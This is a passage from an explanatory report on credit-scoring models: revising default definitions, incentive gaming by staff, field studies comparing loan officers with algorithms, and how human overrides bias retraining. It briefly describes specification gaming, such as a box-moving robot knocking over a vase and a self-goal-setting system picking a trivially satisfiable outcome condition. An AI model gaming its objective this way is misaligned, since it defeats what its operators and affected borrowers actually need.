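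By 2016 Facebook had acknowledged that ranking posts by clicks could damage longer-term engagement (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*). In January 2018 the company announced that its news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", such as comments and conversations between friends. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, from leaked documents, that Facebook's own researchers had found that the new measure rewarded posts that provoked outrage, and that publishers and political parties had changed what they posted to suit it. Facebook later removed part of the formula for political and health posts. The new objective may have been closer to what the company wanted, but it still needed revising once publishers had learned how it worked.

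### Why a target is never finished

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a system's target to a contract. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. People leave such gaps because they can't foresee everything, drafting costs money, or no court could check whether some condition had occurred. Sometimes they leave a gap deliberately and plan to renegotiate when they know more. By this reasoning, a lender that revises its target did not necessarily make a mistake when it first set it.

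Custom and law also fill gaps in contracts between people, but they don't do this for software. A worker whose contract pays her to move boxes will walk around a vase in her path, even if the contract doesn't mention it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. Likewise, an experienced loan officer whose job is to prevent defaults would probably see that pushing a struggling borrower into a second loan defeats the purpose, but a model fitted to first-loan default lacks that information.

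Economists who study incomplete contracts also argue that an employer who can measure only part of a job may do better to weaken the reward for that part. Paying teachers by test scores, for example, may lead them to neglect creative problem-solving. A lender that can't measure hardship among its borrowers might limit how strongly it rewards staff for low arrears. This would also make the credit model's target easier to revise later, because employees whose bonuses depend on the old target may bargain over a new one.

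*The Boundaries of Automation* (Fourati, Schütze and colleagues, 2026) argues that some targets do not fully exist until people start work. It defines a target as a set of criteria that at least partly determines what counts as success or failure at a given time. For example, someone may begin by valuing quality and cost equally, then see that the available options barely differ in cost and decide that quality matters more. The paper calls this target emergence. It argues that even very capable software would not make the person unnecessary, because the person's own judgement helps to create the target.

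The weights in a lender's objective might emerge in this way, though whether a borrower pays by day 90 does not. A credit committee could say that losses and access matter equally, then learn that approving 200 more people a month would cost only £2,000, and give access more weight. The argument is conceptual, and nobody has tested it in lending. People's preferences also depend partly on the options in front of them. Adding an extreme option can make a middle one look more attractive, which psychologists call the compromise effect. A committee that changes its weights after seeing three candidate models should therefore check whether it would have chosen different weights after seeing a different three.

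Software could in principle choose new targets itself. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) studies artificial agents that set their own goals, and observes that an agent seeking only the highest value would keep picking the nearest goal it could achieve. Gershman proposes making a goal lose its appeal once the agent has learned to reach it. A credit system that could choose its own outcome condition might also pick an easy one. For example, if "bad" meant 365 days overdue within 12 months of the borrower receiving the money, no loan could be bad, and a model that predicted no defaults would always be right.

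### Which revisions work on old loans

A lender that kept the date and amount of every payment, rather than only a good or bad label for each loan, can apply many new targets to its old loans instead of having to start collecting data again.

| Revision | Records needed | Can the lender relabel old loans? |
|---|---|---|
| From 90 days overdue to 60 | Due dates and payment dates | Yes |
| From a 12-month window to 24 | The same, for two years | Only loans at least two years old |
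| From default to profit | Interest, fees, recoveries, costs and later loans | Yes, if it kept them |
| Count loans repaid only by borrowing elsewhere | Credit bureau records from the time | Sometimes |
| Count hardship, such as unpaid rent | Borrowers' answers from the time | Not unless it asked |

For an outcome that it never recorded, the lender can only start collecting data and wait for new loans to mature.

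Relabelled loans can mislead too, because staff and borrowers were responding to the old rule. Suppose collectors used to phone people at day 80 to stop them reaching day 90. If the threshold moves to day 60, collectors will phone at day 50, and some borrowers who would once have reached day 60 will pay before then. Marschke and Courty, in *Dynamics of Performance Measurement Systems*, predict more broadly that the correlation between a measure and the real goal shifts once an organisation starts to use the measure. A test on old loans can rule out a poor target but can't guarantee that a promising one will keep working.

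The Covid pandemic showed why lenders need dated records. In spring 2020 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority told lenders to offer struggling borrowers three months without payments, later extended to as many as six, and not to report the pause as arrears. A US law passed that March required lenders to keep reporting an account as up to date if it was up to date before an agreed pause. These rules protected borrowers' credit records but also hid the event that default models were supposed to predict.

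A borrower who took out a loan in November 2019 might have lost her job in April 2020, had a payment holiday until the end of September and then paid nothing. When the 12-month window closed in November 2020, she would have been only about six weeks overdue, so her loan would have counted as good. A model refitted on such loans would learn that people like her repay.

A lender that recorded payment holidays could leave these loans out, but it would lose information about the people the pandemic hit hardest. It could pause the observation period during the holiday, which would correctly label this loan bad, but six months later. It could also check whether borrowers resumed payment. All three options are compromises, because some people took a holiday after losing their income and others only as a precaution. A lender that had not recorded who took a holiday could not compare the options.

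### The price of frequent revision

Every revision makes results harder to compare over time. Suppose a lender's default rate has been rising:

| Outcome condition | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days overdue | 5.0% | 5.4% | 5.8% |
| 120 days overdue | 4.2% | 4.5% | 4.9% |

If managers switch from 90 days to 120 in 2026 and publish only the current measure, the reported rates will be 5.0%, 5.4% and 4.9%, so two years of deterioration will appear to end in an improvement. The managers may have an honest reason for the change, but their bonuses may also depend on the figure. The lender should therefore report both measures for at least a year, and someone whose pay does not depend on either measure should approve the switch. The approver should see a written reason for the change and its expected effect on the reported rate.

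A lender that revised its target every year would also learn little about each target. Labels take 12 months to arrive, so the lender would need two years to see how a full year of loans approved under a new target turned out.

Revising the target can hurt borrowers. A person who spends a year paying down a credit card to qualify may find that the new model gives this less weight. Frequent changes can make a score harder to game, but they also frustrate people who are making the improvements the lender wanted. Revision also takes staff time. Courty and Marschke suggest that the cost of monitoring and modifying performance measures may make them uneconomical for many organisations.

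### Reviews, triggers and standing limits

Like retraining, a review of the target can follow a fixed schedule or be triggered by alarms. A fixed annual review has an extra advantage for targets, because managers can't time it to hide a bad quarter. It also gives people a chance to notice slow changes that would never set off an alarm. However, it can become a routine meeting where everyone agrees to leave the target as it is.

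The lender can decide in advance that certain events will prompt a review, such as a new law, a new type of loan or a large payment-holiday scheme. It can also set numerical triggers. For example, if 70% of the loans labelled bad used to end in a loss and now only 45% do, the label no longer identifies the loans that cost the lender money. The lender should fix these thresholds in advance, as Shoeibi and colleagues did for their drift audit. That audit would not detect a stale target, because it keeps the definition of default fixed. To detect one, a lender needs to compare its labels with something else, such as eventual losses or complaints.

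A standing limit is a boundary that no update may cross, even to improve the target. For example, a lender might forbid any model that approves loans whose repayments would exceed a set share of the borrower's income after rent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a system holds constant every attribute the target omits, and the target weights the rest as people do, any gain in the target is an equal gain in true utility. But strict limits can block improvement. In the ranking example, holding diversity and well-being at 7 leaves no resources for more revenue or engagement, so true utility stays at 16 instead of reaching 20.

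Combining limits with regular updates solves this problem in the model. At each step, people let the system change only the most and least sensitive attributes. Starting from the table's first row, the system could first trade well-being for revenue until both reached 5, then trade diversity for engagement until those also reached 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure leads to the best possible state. However, people must still know the sensitivities, and the system must leave everything else alone.

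A real lender can't list everything its decisions affect, so it should set standing limits only on a few harms that no extra profit would justify. These limits also need reviewing, because conditions change. For example, a cap on repayments as a share of income protects borrowers less if food and energy become much more expensive.

### How long a target should last

None of these works measures the best interval between target revisions. The job-training measures changed in 1990 and 2000, but nobody compared that schedule with any other.

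Li and colleagues come closest, with a theoretical model of when a firm should replace the measure by which it judges a worker. The job has two tasks, and the measure is more sensitive to one of them, but at first nobody knows which. A worker who neglects one task without being penalized learns where the measure is weak. The firm can pay to replace the measure, which makes that knowledge worthless.

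The best policy depends on how much the firm and the worker value their future together. If they value it highly, the firm can offer strong enough incentives without ever replacing the measure. If they value it very little, no policy works and they should part. If they value it moderately and replacement is not too expensive, the firm should replace the measure at random, with the same probability in every period, so that the worker cannot count on using what he learns. With a probability of one in eight each quarter, a measure would last two years on average. But if workers discover a measure's weakness mainly through experience, whether or not they neglect any of their work, the firm may do better to replace each measure on a fixed schedule.

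The model assumes that the firm has many equally good measures to choose from, but a lender may have only two or three sensible definitions of a bad loan. Random replacement would also be hard on borrowers, who need to know what the lender expects of them. Replacing measures at random makes more sense for judging staff or brokers. Courty and Marschke suggest a cheaper way to create surprise, by keeping the measure but checking it on a random date within a long window. A lender could inspect a sample of overdue accounts on unannounced days, so that collectors would gain less by concentrating on day 89.

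A lender with a 12-month outcome condition could sensibly review its target once a year, usually leave it unchanged, and revise it earlier if a trigger shows that it has stopped working. A lender that makes seven-day loans could judge a new target much sooner.

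## Evidence from lending on human review of individual decisions

A lender can review its model's target once a year, but a loan officer may need half an hour to review each application. The lender might want these case reviews for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as having somebody answerable for each decision, but the usual argument is that the officer will catch the model's mistakes. Researchers have tested that argument at several lenders, and their results look contradictory until one compares what the people in each study knew and what their employers rewarded.

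### The case for a second look

A credit model uses hard information, meaning facts recorded in a standard form, such as income, debts and past payments. A loan officer can also gather soft information, which is difficult to standardise, such as whether an applicant's account of a bad year is believable or whether a daughter has offered to help with the instalments.

People may also recognise an unusual case. The psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that reliably predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given night. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore its prediction. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of loan officers in China, describes a similar case. An applicant's record showed a pending lawsuit, which is normally a bad sign, but the applicant was the plaintiff.

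Finally, people can react sooner than a model when conditions change. If a large local employer closes, a model trained on 12-month outcomes will not reflect the closure for at least a year, but a loan officer who hears the news can take it into account the same day.

Extra information has to be good enough to pay for the time it takes to collect. Suppose the model gives 200 applicants a 15% risk of default. As before, a repaid loan earns £120 and a default costs £880, so the lender refuses them all, although 170 would repay. Now an officer interviews each of them, at a cost of £20, and approves those who explain their finances convincingly. If 68 of the 170 good applicants and 3 of the 30 bad ones manage this, the loans earn

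68 × £120 − 3 × £880 = £5,520,

which leaves £1,520 after paying for the interviews. If 7 of the 30 bad applicants talk their way through, the loans earn only £2,000, and the lender would have done better to skip the interviews. In this example, review pays only if the officer approves no more than four of the 30.

### The case against

Two officers may judge the same file differently, and so may one officer on different days. When those differences are unrelated to repayment, they only add errors. An officer who approved some of the 200 applicants at random would lose an average of £30 per loan.

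Officers may also make poor use of the facts they have. In *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, Liu (2022) studied a small-business lender where he could see all the recorded information that officers had. He measured how much of their decisions those records explained and attributed the rest to soft information. A machine-learning model used the records much better than the officers did. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, officers used fewer of the recorded facts, gave more weight to whatever stood out, and tended to combine the facts in a simple linear way, as if each extra debt added the same risk whatever the person earned.

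Tired or busy people may handle soft information badly too. Soft information generally improved lending decisions at a large American credit union, according to MIT Sloan's summary of the research. But *Making Sense of Soft Information* (Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman, 2018) found that it led to worse loans when officers were busy or distracted. A good model may make inattention worse. Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that people have less reason to concentrate as the software improves, so a stronger algorithm can produce worse results once a person is involved.

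An officer's interests can differ from the lender's, which economists call an agency problem. The British examiners whose bonuses depended on early defaults are one example. Others include an officer who wants to help a friend or needs three more approvals to reach a monthly target. Officers may also be prejudiced, and being free to act on soft information lets them act on a dislike of someone's accent.

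Interviews also take staff time. If officers spent half an hour on each of the example lender's 10,000 monthly applications, they would need 5,000 hours a month, or the full-time work of about 31 people.

### A car lender that ran people and software side by side

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, compared human underwriters with full automation. A large American car lender introduced automated underwriting in 2013 but kept its human underwriters. Each application had an equal chance of going to a person or to the machine. About 2 million applications from some 4,000 dealerships in 40 states led to about 140,000 loans.

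The machine's loans earned a profit of 29.1%, compared with 26.4% for the underwriters' loans. The difference is 2.7 percentage points (approximate 95% interval 2.2 to 3.2), a relative gain of 10.2%. The machine's loans were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, a relative reduction of 6.8%. Many of the loans were still running when the researchers measured profit, but the profit gap was a similar 2.5 points among the 18,887 loans with fully observed outcomes.

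Some of the extra profit came from the machine's interest rates, which were 0.44 points higher on average. Lenders compete for dealers' loans, so an underwriter can offer a lower rate to win a contract. The lower rate benefits the borrower and adds to the underwriter's tally of contracts, but it doesn't necessarily benefit the lender.

Agency problems were clearest around one of the lender's rules. If a high-risk borrower's loan exceeded 125% of the car's value, the lender imposed restrictions and required a higher interest rate. For a car worth $10,000, the limit was $12,500, so an underwriter could avoid the restrictions by approving $12,490. Human underwriters made an unusual number of loans just under the limit, to riskier people and at lower rates than the machine charged. The machine's profit advantage was 7.5 points on these loans, compared with 2.3 points on similar loans away from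 the limit.

The extra defaults took a long time to appear. The table shows how much more the machine reduced defaults on loans just under the limit than on the comparison loans.

| Months after the loan began | Extra reduction in default, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0.4 |
| 18 | 1.6 |
| 24 | 4.3 |
| 30 | 6.0 |
| 36 | 8.0 |

The differences at 12 and 18 months are too small to distinguish from chance. A manager who judged underwriters on 12-month defaults would have seen almost nothing wrong with these loans.

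The human underwriters did worse on difficult cases. Among borrowers with low credit scores and high debts relative to their income, the machine's profit advantage was 4.2 points, compared with 1.8 points among the others. Jansen and colleagues also measured complexity directly, as the expected error in predicting whether a loan defaults, and the machine's lead grew as complexity increased. According to the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, people and software performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans. The underwriters' results got worse as loans became riskier and more complex, while the machine's stayed fairly stable.

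The random assignment makes this strong evidence about replacing people at this lender. But profit was measured per loan made, not per application received, so the machine's advantage in total profit would be smaller if its higher rates lost some contracts to other lenders. The experiment also compared underwriters with the machine, so it cannot show whether they could have improved its decisions by reviewing them.

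### A slider for trade credit

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested what happens when people can adjust a model's recommendation. The lenders were suppliers that offer trade credit, which means they deliver goods to business customers and let them pay later. The suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, a company that scores each customer from 0 to 100 on how likely it is to pay on time and recommends how much credit to allow it.

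The researchers designed an on-screen slider that a supplier could use to raise or lower the recommended credit line. In November 2018 Credit2B gave it to a randomly chosen half of 428 suppliers and told them to use it when they had private information about a customer. The others saw the same recommendations without the slider. Together the 428 suppliers had almost 500,000 customers.

Both groups could already depart from the recommendations to some extent, depending on their employers' rules. Before the trial, the credit they gave differed from the recommended line by about 51% on average. This difference grew by about 18 percentage points more in the group with the slider than in the group without it. Suppliers did not lend more in total, and they made many small cuts and fewer, large increases.

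Over the next two months, late payment fell by 13% more among suppliers with the slider. They also sent fewer debts to collection agencies, and their customers' average score from Experian, another credit-scoring company, rose by two or three points more on a 100-point scale.

The improvement came from privately owned customers with no presence on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. Among customers that were listed on a stock exchange or had social media accounts, suppliers with the slider did no better than those without it. Costello and colleagues suggest that software can now gather enough data about such firms that a person can add little. A supplier may still know more about a small firm with no public profile, because it sees the firm's orders and talks to its staff.

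When several suppliers competed for the same customer, the slider made credit risk worse. Late payment increased, and customers' average Experian score fell by 1.2 points relative to the comparison group. The suppliers may have accepted this risk to win business, since total orders grew by 68% more among those with the slider. That is a surprisingly large effect for two months. The figures also rely partly on customers' own projections and are not broken down by customer, so they cannot show that the riskier credit produced the sales.

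If the suppliers accepted more risk to make more sales, the rise in late payments does not by itself show that their adjustments were mistakes. The model's target was on-time payment, but the suppliers also wanted to sell goods. People can account for a goal that the model's target leaves out, though their employer may disagree with how much weight they give it.

The results cover only two months, and "default" here could mean paying a few days late, which is much milder than failing to repay a bank loan. The researchers did not register before the trial which customer groups they would compare, so some differences between groups may be due to chance. However, they ran an automated search for the customers whose credit changed most, and it also picked out private firms with little social media presence. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

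### Loan officers with the final say

The Chinese company in Chen and colleagues' study has tried three ways of deciding on small-business loans. Loan officers decided from 2016 to 2020, and software decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought officers back. A new cap on interest rates, 24% for this lender, meant the company could no longer charge very risky borrowers enough to cover their defaults. Competition had also pushed it to look for new customers, for whom soft information was presumably more important.

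The AI currently collects more than 20,000 variables about an applicant and recommends whether to approve the loan, as well as its amount, interest rate and term. The company then assigns the case at random to a loan officer, who meets the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision. The researchers began with 28,137 loans approved in 2024 and excluded all but about 18,500, mainly because many of the others had not yet matured.

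Officers changed the terms substantially. The study's December 2025 draft gives these averages:

| | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit line, in yuan | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit per loan, in yuan | 13,377 (estimated) | 13,153 |

The officers made larger, cheaper and longer loans for slightly less profit. To measure their contribution on each loan, Chen and colleagues calculated

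100 × (profit on the officer's terms − estimated profit on the AI's terms) / amount lent.

Suppose the AI recommends lending 100,000 yuan at 18% for a year and the officer approves 150,000 at 15%. If the borrower repays, the officer's loan earns 22,500 yuan and the AI's would have earned 18,000. The officer's contribution is the difference, 4,500 yuan, divided by the 150,000 lent, or 3%. If the borrower pays no interest and half the principal is lost, the officer's loan loses 75,000 yuan and the AI's would have lost 50,000. The contribution is then −16.7%, because the larger loan loses more.

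The actual results were lopsided in the same way. In the December draft, officers improved profit on 52% of loans, and their median contribution was 0.02%. Their average contribution was about −0.5%, because a few loans went very badly. The April 2026 revision instead reports a positive average for the same company's 2024 loans. The average is probably so close to zero that choices in the calculation determine whether it is positive or negative. Neither version deducts the officers' pay, so a small positive average might not cover the cost of the interviews.

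The AI's profit is also hypothetical. Chen and colleagues assumed that a borrower who repaid a given share of the officer's loan would have repaid the same share of the AI's loan. But someone who accepts a loan at 14.5% might turn it down at 18%, or accept it and struggle with the higher payments. In either case, the estimate would overstate the AI's profit.

A larger problem is how the study treats refusals. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that officers approved. (This does not mean that officers overturned 61% of its refusals, because the data leave out applicants whom the officers turned down.) The company would not have made these loans if it had followed the AI's advice, but the researchers compare them with imaginary loans on the terms that the AI suggested in case the company approved them anyway. They also tried replacing the AI's interest rate with the company's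 average rate from the previous month, but this still treats an applicant the AI would have refused as a borrower. The study is therefore better evidence of how well officers set the terms of a loan than of whether they were right to overturn a refusal.

### What made officers better or worse

Differences between officers' decisions are more informative than the average. Officers had to record their reasons and what they learned in the meeting, so Chen and colleagues could search their notes for soft information. The table shows how officers' contribution varied with circumstances, according to the December draft. A point is one yuan of profit per 100 yuan lent.

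| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in officers' contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Notes mention support from the borrower's family | 7.7% | +0.86 points |
| Notes explain a lawsuit | 8.3% | +0.60 |
| Long notes | 26.9% | +0.52 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same hometown | 5.0% | −1.05 |
| Officer is behind colleagues in number of approvals | 55.1% | −0.70 |
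| Last working hour on Friday | 2.9% | −0.63 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1.39 |
| Officer has little experience of the borrower's industry | 21.6% | −0.68 |
| Half hour before the office dinner | 8.0% | −0.37 |
| Busiest hours of the day | 25.6% | −0.24 |

Soft information seems to help. One officer noted that a borrower's son was willing to share the interest payments, which no credit register would show. But officers wrote these notes to justify loans they had decided to approve, and the study has no such notes on applicants they refused. A convincing story may also be a sign of a capable borrower rather than the reason the loan did well.

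The result for hometown ties is easier to interpret because the company assigned cases to officers at random. An officer who shares a borrower's hometown may be more lenient, for example by charging a lower interest rate. The company itself had created some of the pressure to approve loans by putting up a large screen that showed officers one another's progress in real time.

The evidence on fatigue is weaker. The time-of-day effects were among the smallest, and they lost statistical significance when the researchers analysed all the factors together. Whether a borrower had other loans made the biggest difference. In their December draft, Chen and colleagues attributed this to such cases being too complex for officers to handle well. In the April draft, they attributed it to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on software even when it performs better. The data fit both explanations,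 but the remedy depends on which is right. Officers need fewer complex cases if they are overwhelmed, but may need to see how the software has performed if they distrust it.

Until 1 July 2024, the company paid officers a salary and a bonus without explicitly considering loan quality. It then began giving equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on the officer's loans from the previous 12 months. After the change, soft information was associated with larger gains, and the losses linked to hometown ties and Friday afternoons were no longer statistically significant. But officers did worse on complex cases, and the time-of-day effects appeared only after the change. Chen and colleagues suggest that decisions became more tiring once officers had to worry about loan quality.

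Other things may also have changed in July, and officers had another six months' experience of working with the AI. As with the car loans, the new measure could also miss later defaults, because it covers only 12 months and officers were approving credit for two years on average.

### Showing people the model's reasons

*The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, showed some loan evaluators the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation and showed others only the recommendation. Lu describes the results in an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*.

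The algorithm was already accurate, so evaluators did best to follow it most of the time, and those who disagreed too often made the decisions worse. Seeing the algorithm's reasons did not make evaluators disagree much more often, but their disagreements were more likely to be right. The useful disagreements came when the reasons seemed inconsistent with the case or with one another. For instance, the algorithm might recommend refusing an applicant but list a steady income and no missed payments as the top factors.

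Lu reports that the gains came mainly from approving good applicants whom the algorithm would have refused, without a significant increase in risky approvals. Retraining on accepted borrowers tends not to correct these mistaken refusals, so people who could spot them would be especially useful to a lender that retrains its algorithm this way. The interview does not give the size of these effects or explain how Lu established that a refused applicant would have repaid.

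A related experiment at an Asian microloan company suggests that explanations work best when people have other information to check them against. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found that evaluators made better decisions, with less gender bias, when they had both the machine's explanations and a large amount of information about applicants. The combination seems to have made them reconsider their first impressions.

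### Prejudice when the lender carries no risk

Researchers usually find it hard to tell whether a loan officer who refuses more Black applicants is prejudiced or has noticed something about their finances that the researchers cannot see. The Paycheck Protection Program, which supported American small businesses during the Covid pandemic, largely removed the second explanation. Private lenders chose which firms to serve, but the federal government guaranteed the loans, so lenders had little reason to worry about default.

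Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, found that Black-owned firms got Paycheck Protection Program loans mainly from online lenders with automated processes, especially in areas with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their processing, they began lending more to Black-owned firms. NBER's *Racial Disparities in Paycheck Protection Program Lending* (2021), a summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that these firms were least likely to borrow from small and mid-sized banks, where personal judgement had the most influence.

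Prejudice was only part of the explanation, because automation also made small loans cheaper to process and helped banks reach customers further away, both of which benefited Black-owned firms. But differences in applications, existing banking relationships, business performance and fraud could not fully account for the gap, which strengthens the case that human bias contributed.

The software in this study mostly processed applications and did not have to predict who would repay. A credit model trained on past lending could reproduce old prejudices, as could a model trained to predict a poorly chosen target. Howell and colleagues' evidence therefore supports removing human discretion from routine steps where an officer has nothing useful to add, such as checking documents, but it does not show that an automated credit score would be fair.

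### Why the findings differ

The car-loan and trade-credit studies have seemingly conflicting results for difficult cases. Underwriters fell furthest behind the model on complex loans, yet suppliers improved most on the model for obscure private firms. This is probably because the suppliers dealt with their customers regularly and knew things that were not in the file. The car lender bought loans from thousands of dealers, so its underwriters had much less opportunity to know the borrowers. Without another source of information, a person will also find it hard to judge cases that are hard to predict from the file.

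This matters for lenders that send only borderline applications to a loan officer. A small prediction error could change the decision on an application near the cut-off, but the officer may not be able to find that error. It would make more sense to send applications that the officer could learn more about, such as one with an unexplained lawsuit, or one from a business with a short credit history and customers the officer can call.

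People also had different amounts of freedom in these studies. Car underwriters decided without the algorithm, and Chinese loan officers could change every term the algorithm proposed. In Lu's experiment, evaluators gained by making a few well-chosen corrections to an accurate recommendation. When a model is good, the average value of human changes depends heavily on how many unnecessary changes people make. A lender could, for instance, let officers overturn a refusal when they have documented new information, but not let them increase the loan or cut the rate on a hunch.

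Staff incentives affected the results in both the American car loans and the Chinese business loans. Underwriters who wanted to win contracts and officers who needed approvals took risks that their employers would not have chosen. Replacing them with software removed these incentives as well as human judgement, so some of the software's advantage may reflect badly designed pay. A lender might achieve part of the same gain by changing how it rewards staff.

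Finally, the studies measured success in different ways, none of which includes the borrower's interests. Jansen and colleagues measured profit on real loans, Costello and colleagues mainly late payment and credit scores, and Chen and colleagues compared real profit with an estimate. The Chinese officers charged 3.6 percentage points less than the AI recommended, which saves a borrower 3,640 yuan a year on a 100,000-yuan loan. The lender may regard that as lost income, but a public authority weighing access to affordable credit might not.

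### Trials on models that may not have been learning

These experiments provide little evidence about reviewing a model that changes. Jansen and colleagues do not mention retraining the car lender's machine in their 2021 presentation. Chen and colleagues describe the Chinese company's AI as a single system throughout 2024, without saying whether the company refitted it. Retraining does not come up in Lu's interview either.

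Costello and colleagues report that Credit2B had introduced the current version of its score in 2017 and updated customers' scores every month as new data arrived. These updates do not show that Credit2B refitted the underlying model during the trial. Credit2B did not save the slider movements, so the model could not have learned from them directly. However, the amount a supplier lent might have affected a customer's later Credit2B score. A supplier that extended more credit could have appeared to predict an improvement that its own decision had caused. The researchers therefore relied mainly on Experian's scores, which did not use Credit2B's lending data.

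A lender with an adaptive model would find it hard to run a clean trial of its own. It could send a random half of applications to officers with the power to change the model's decision and let the model decide the rest. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the default rate from 5% to 4.5%, it would need about 28,000 loans in each half. At 6,000 loans a month, that would take more than nine months, and the last outcomes would not be known for another 12. The lender would probably have refitted its model at least once by then. It could keep one version fixed for the trial, or record which version each officer was reviewing and compare results within each version. Otherwise, an apparent improvement in the officers' judgement might only mean that the new model made different mistakes.

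## What overrides teach the system and its overseers

In an adaptive system, an override changes the training data as well as the decision. When a loan officer approves someone the model would refuse, the lender gets a repayment outcome that it would otherwise lack, and it loses one when an officer refuses someone the model would approve. Officers also have difficulty judging the model, because nobody sees how refused applicants would have repaid.

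### How good overrides can spoil a model

The refitted model estimates P(y = 1 | x, approved), the risk of default among approved applicants with features x. The lender needs P(y = 1 | x), the risk among all applicants with those features. The two differ if officers also base approvals on z, information outside x that helps predict repayment.

Suppose that 1,000 of the 4,000 people the model refuses each month are self-employed with short trading histories. Their true risk of default is 15%, which the model estimates correctly from 400 old loans, 60 of which defaulted. Officers find that 200 of the 1,000 have a signed contract with a reliable customer. They approve only those 200, and eight of them default. As these loans mature, the lender adds them to its records.

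| Records for this group | Loans | Defaults | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old loans only | 400 | 60 | 15.0% |
| With one month of overrides | 600 | 68 | 11.3% |
| With two months of overrides | 800 | 76 | 9.5% |

At 9.5%, the group's estimated default rate is below the 10% cut-off, so the refitted model approves all 1,000, with or without a contract. If a repaid loan earns £120 and a default costs £880, as before, the officers' 200 loans earned £16,000 a month. The model's 1,000 loans include 150 defaults and lose £30,000 a month. Later refits would correct the estimate, but the first complete labels would arrive a year later. By then the lender would have lost about £360,000, even though the officers had done nothing wrong.

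Refusals can distort the records too. If officers turn down 100 of the 6,000 people the model would approve, and 40 of those would have defaulted, the lender records 260 defaults among 5,900 loans. The recorded default rate is then 4.4%, but it would have been 5% without the officers. A manager who sees the lower rate might decide that the officers are no longer needed, and removing them would bring the rate back up to 5%.

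Loan officers' prejudice can bias the model even if nobody records a prejudiced judgement. Suppose 500 people from one neighbourhood apply for loans, and their true default risk is 8%. Officers who dislike the area turn away 400 of them, regardless of their finances. With only 100 loans, there is about an 18% chance that the observed default rate exceeds the 10% cut-off, compared with less than 5% if the lender had made all 500. If it does, the model may start refusing people from the area, which would leave the lender with no new outcomes to correct it.

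Officers who hold a group to a higher standard can also cause the opposite error. They approve only the group's safest members, so the model underestimates the risk of the rest.

### What to record about each override

The simplest protection is to leave override loans out of the training data. In the example, this would keep the estimate at 15%, but the lender would learn nothing from what its officers had found out. A better option is to record the contract as a feature, so that the model can learn that applicants with one carry a 4% risk. If 20% of the group have a contract, the other 80% must have a risk of 17.75% for the average to be 15%.

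This only works if officers also record contracts for the people they refuse. Chen and colleagues had no such notes from the Chinese lender.

For each case that an officer reviews, the lender should keep:

- the model's version, prediction and recommendation, saved before the officer acts
- how the case reached the officer, and its chance of selection if the lender chose at random
- whether the officer had seen the recommendation before deciding
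- any new fact the officer relied on, in a standard form, whether or not the officer overrode the model
- the final decision, the terms of the loan and, later, the outcome

Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, recommend a similar log for systems that flag uncertain predictions. They think requiring reasons for both agreement and disagreement is probably the strongest safeguard against rubber-stamping, but say researchers still need to find out which forms of documentation improve decisions. For retraining, a checkable fact such as "has a 12-month contract" is much more useful than an opinion such as "seemed trustworthy", because developers can turn the fact into a feature.

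### A supervisor who may never find out

Even with a careful log, the person supervising an algorithm may misjudge it. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models this problem mathematically. A supervisor repeatedly makes the same kind of decision, such as whether to order a biopsy, with advice from a machine. She learns whether the machine was right only if she acts; without a biopsy, she never finds out whether the patient was ill.

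Acting is the right choice in a share p of cases. The supervisor forms her own judgement of each case and sees the machine's recommendation. The machine is either more or less accurate than she is. She knows how accurate each kind of machine would be, but not which kind she has, so she assigns a probability b to its being the more accurate kind. She acts when the evidence, weighted by that belief, makes it likely enough that acting is right.

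After each case that she verifies, she updates her belief by Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × P(recommendation | truth, better machine) / P(recommendation | truth, worse machine),

where the odds are b / (1 − b). After a case that she does not verify, she leaves her belief as it was. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias.

As an invented example, suppose the supervisor correctly classifies 80% of ill patients and 80% of healthy ones. A better machine would correctly classify 90% of each group, and a worse one 70%. A fifth of patients are ill, and she orders a biopsy if the chance of illness is at least 20%. She then follows the machine when b is above 50% and her own judgement when b is below it.

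Each correct recommendation that she verifies multiplies her odds by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. Each mistake multiplies them by 0.1/0.3, or one third, so one mistake outweighs four correct recommendations. Her belief therefore tends to rise only if more than about 81% of the recommendations she verifies are correct.

De Véricourt and Gurkan compare two simpler arrangements. If the supervisor always follows her own judgement and only watches the machine, she eventually learns whether it is the better or the worse kind, because she sometimes orders a biopsy that it advised against and can check that recommendation too. If she always follows the machine, she can check only its recommendations to biopsy. Among 1,000 patients, a better machine would recommend biopsies for 180 ill people and 80 healthy ones. Only 69% of these recommendations are correct, and she never sees that the machine also correctly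 spared 720 healthy patients, so she gradually concludes that it is the worse kind.

In the main model, the supervisor moves between the two arrangements. While she trusts a better machine, its false alarms reduce her trust. Once she goes back to her own judgement, she starts to see cases where the machine was right to advise against a biopsy, and her trust recovers. The proof shows that this cycle can continue forever.

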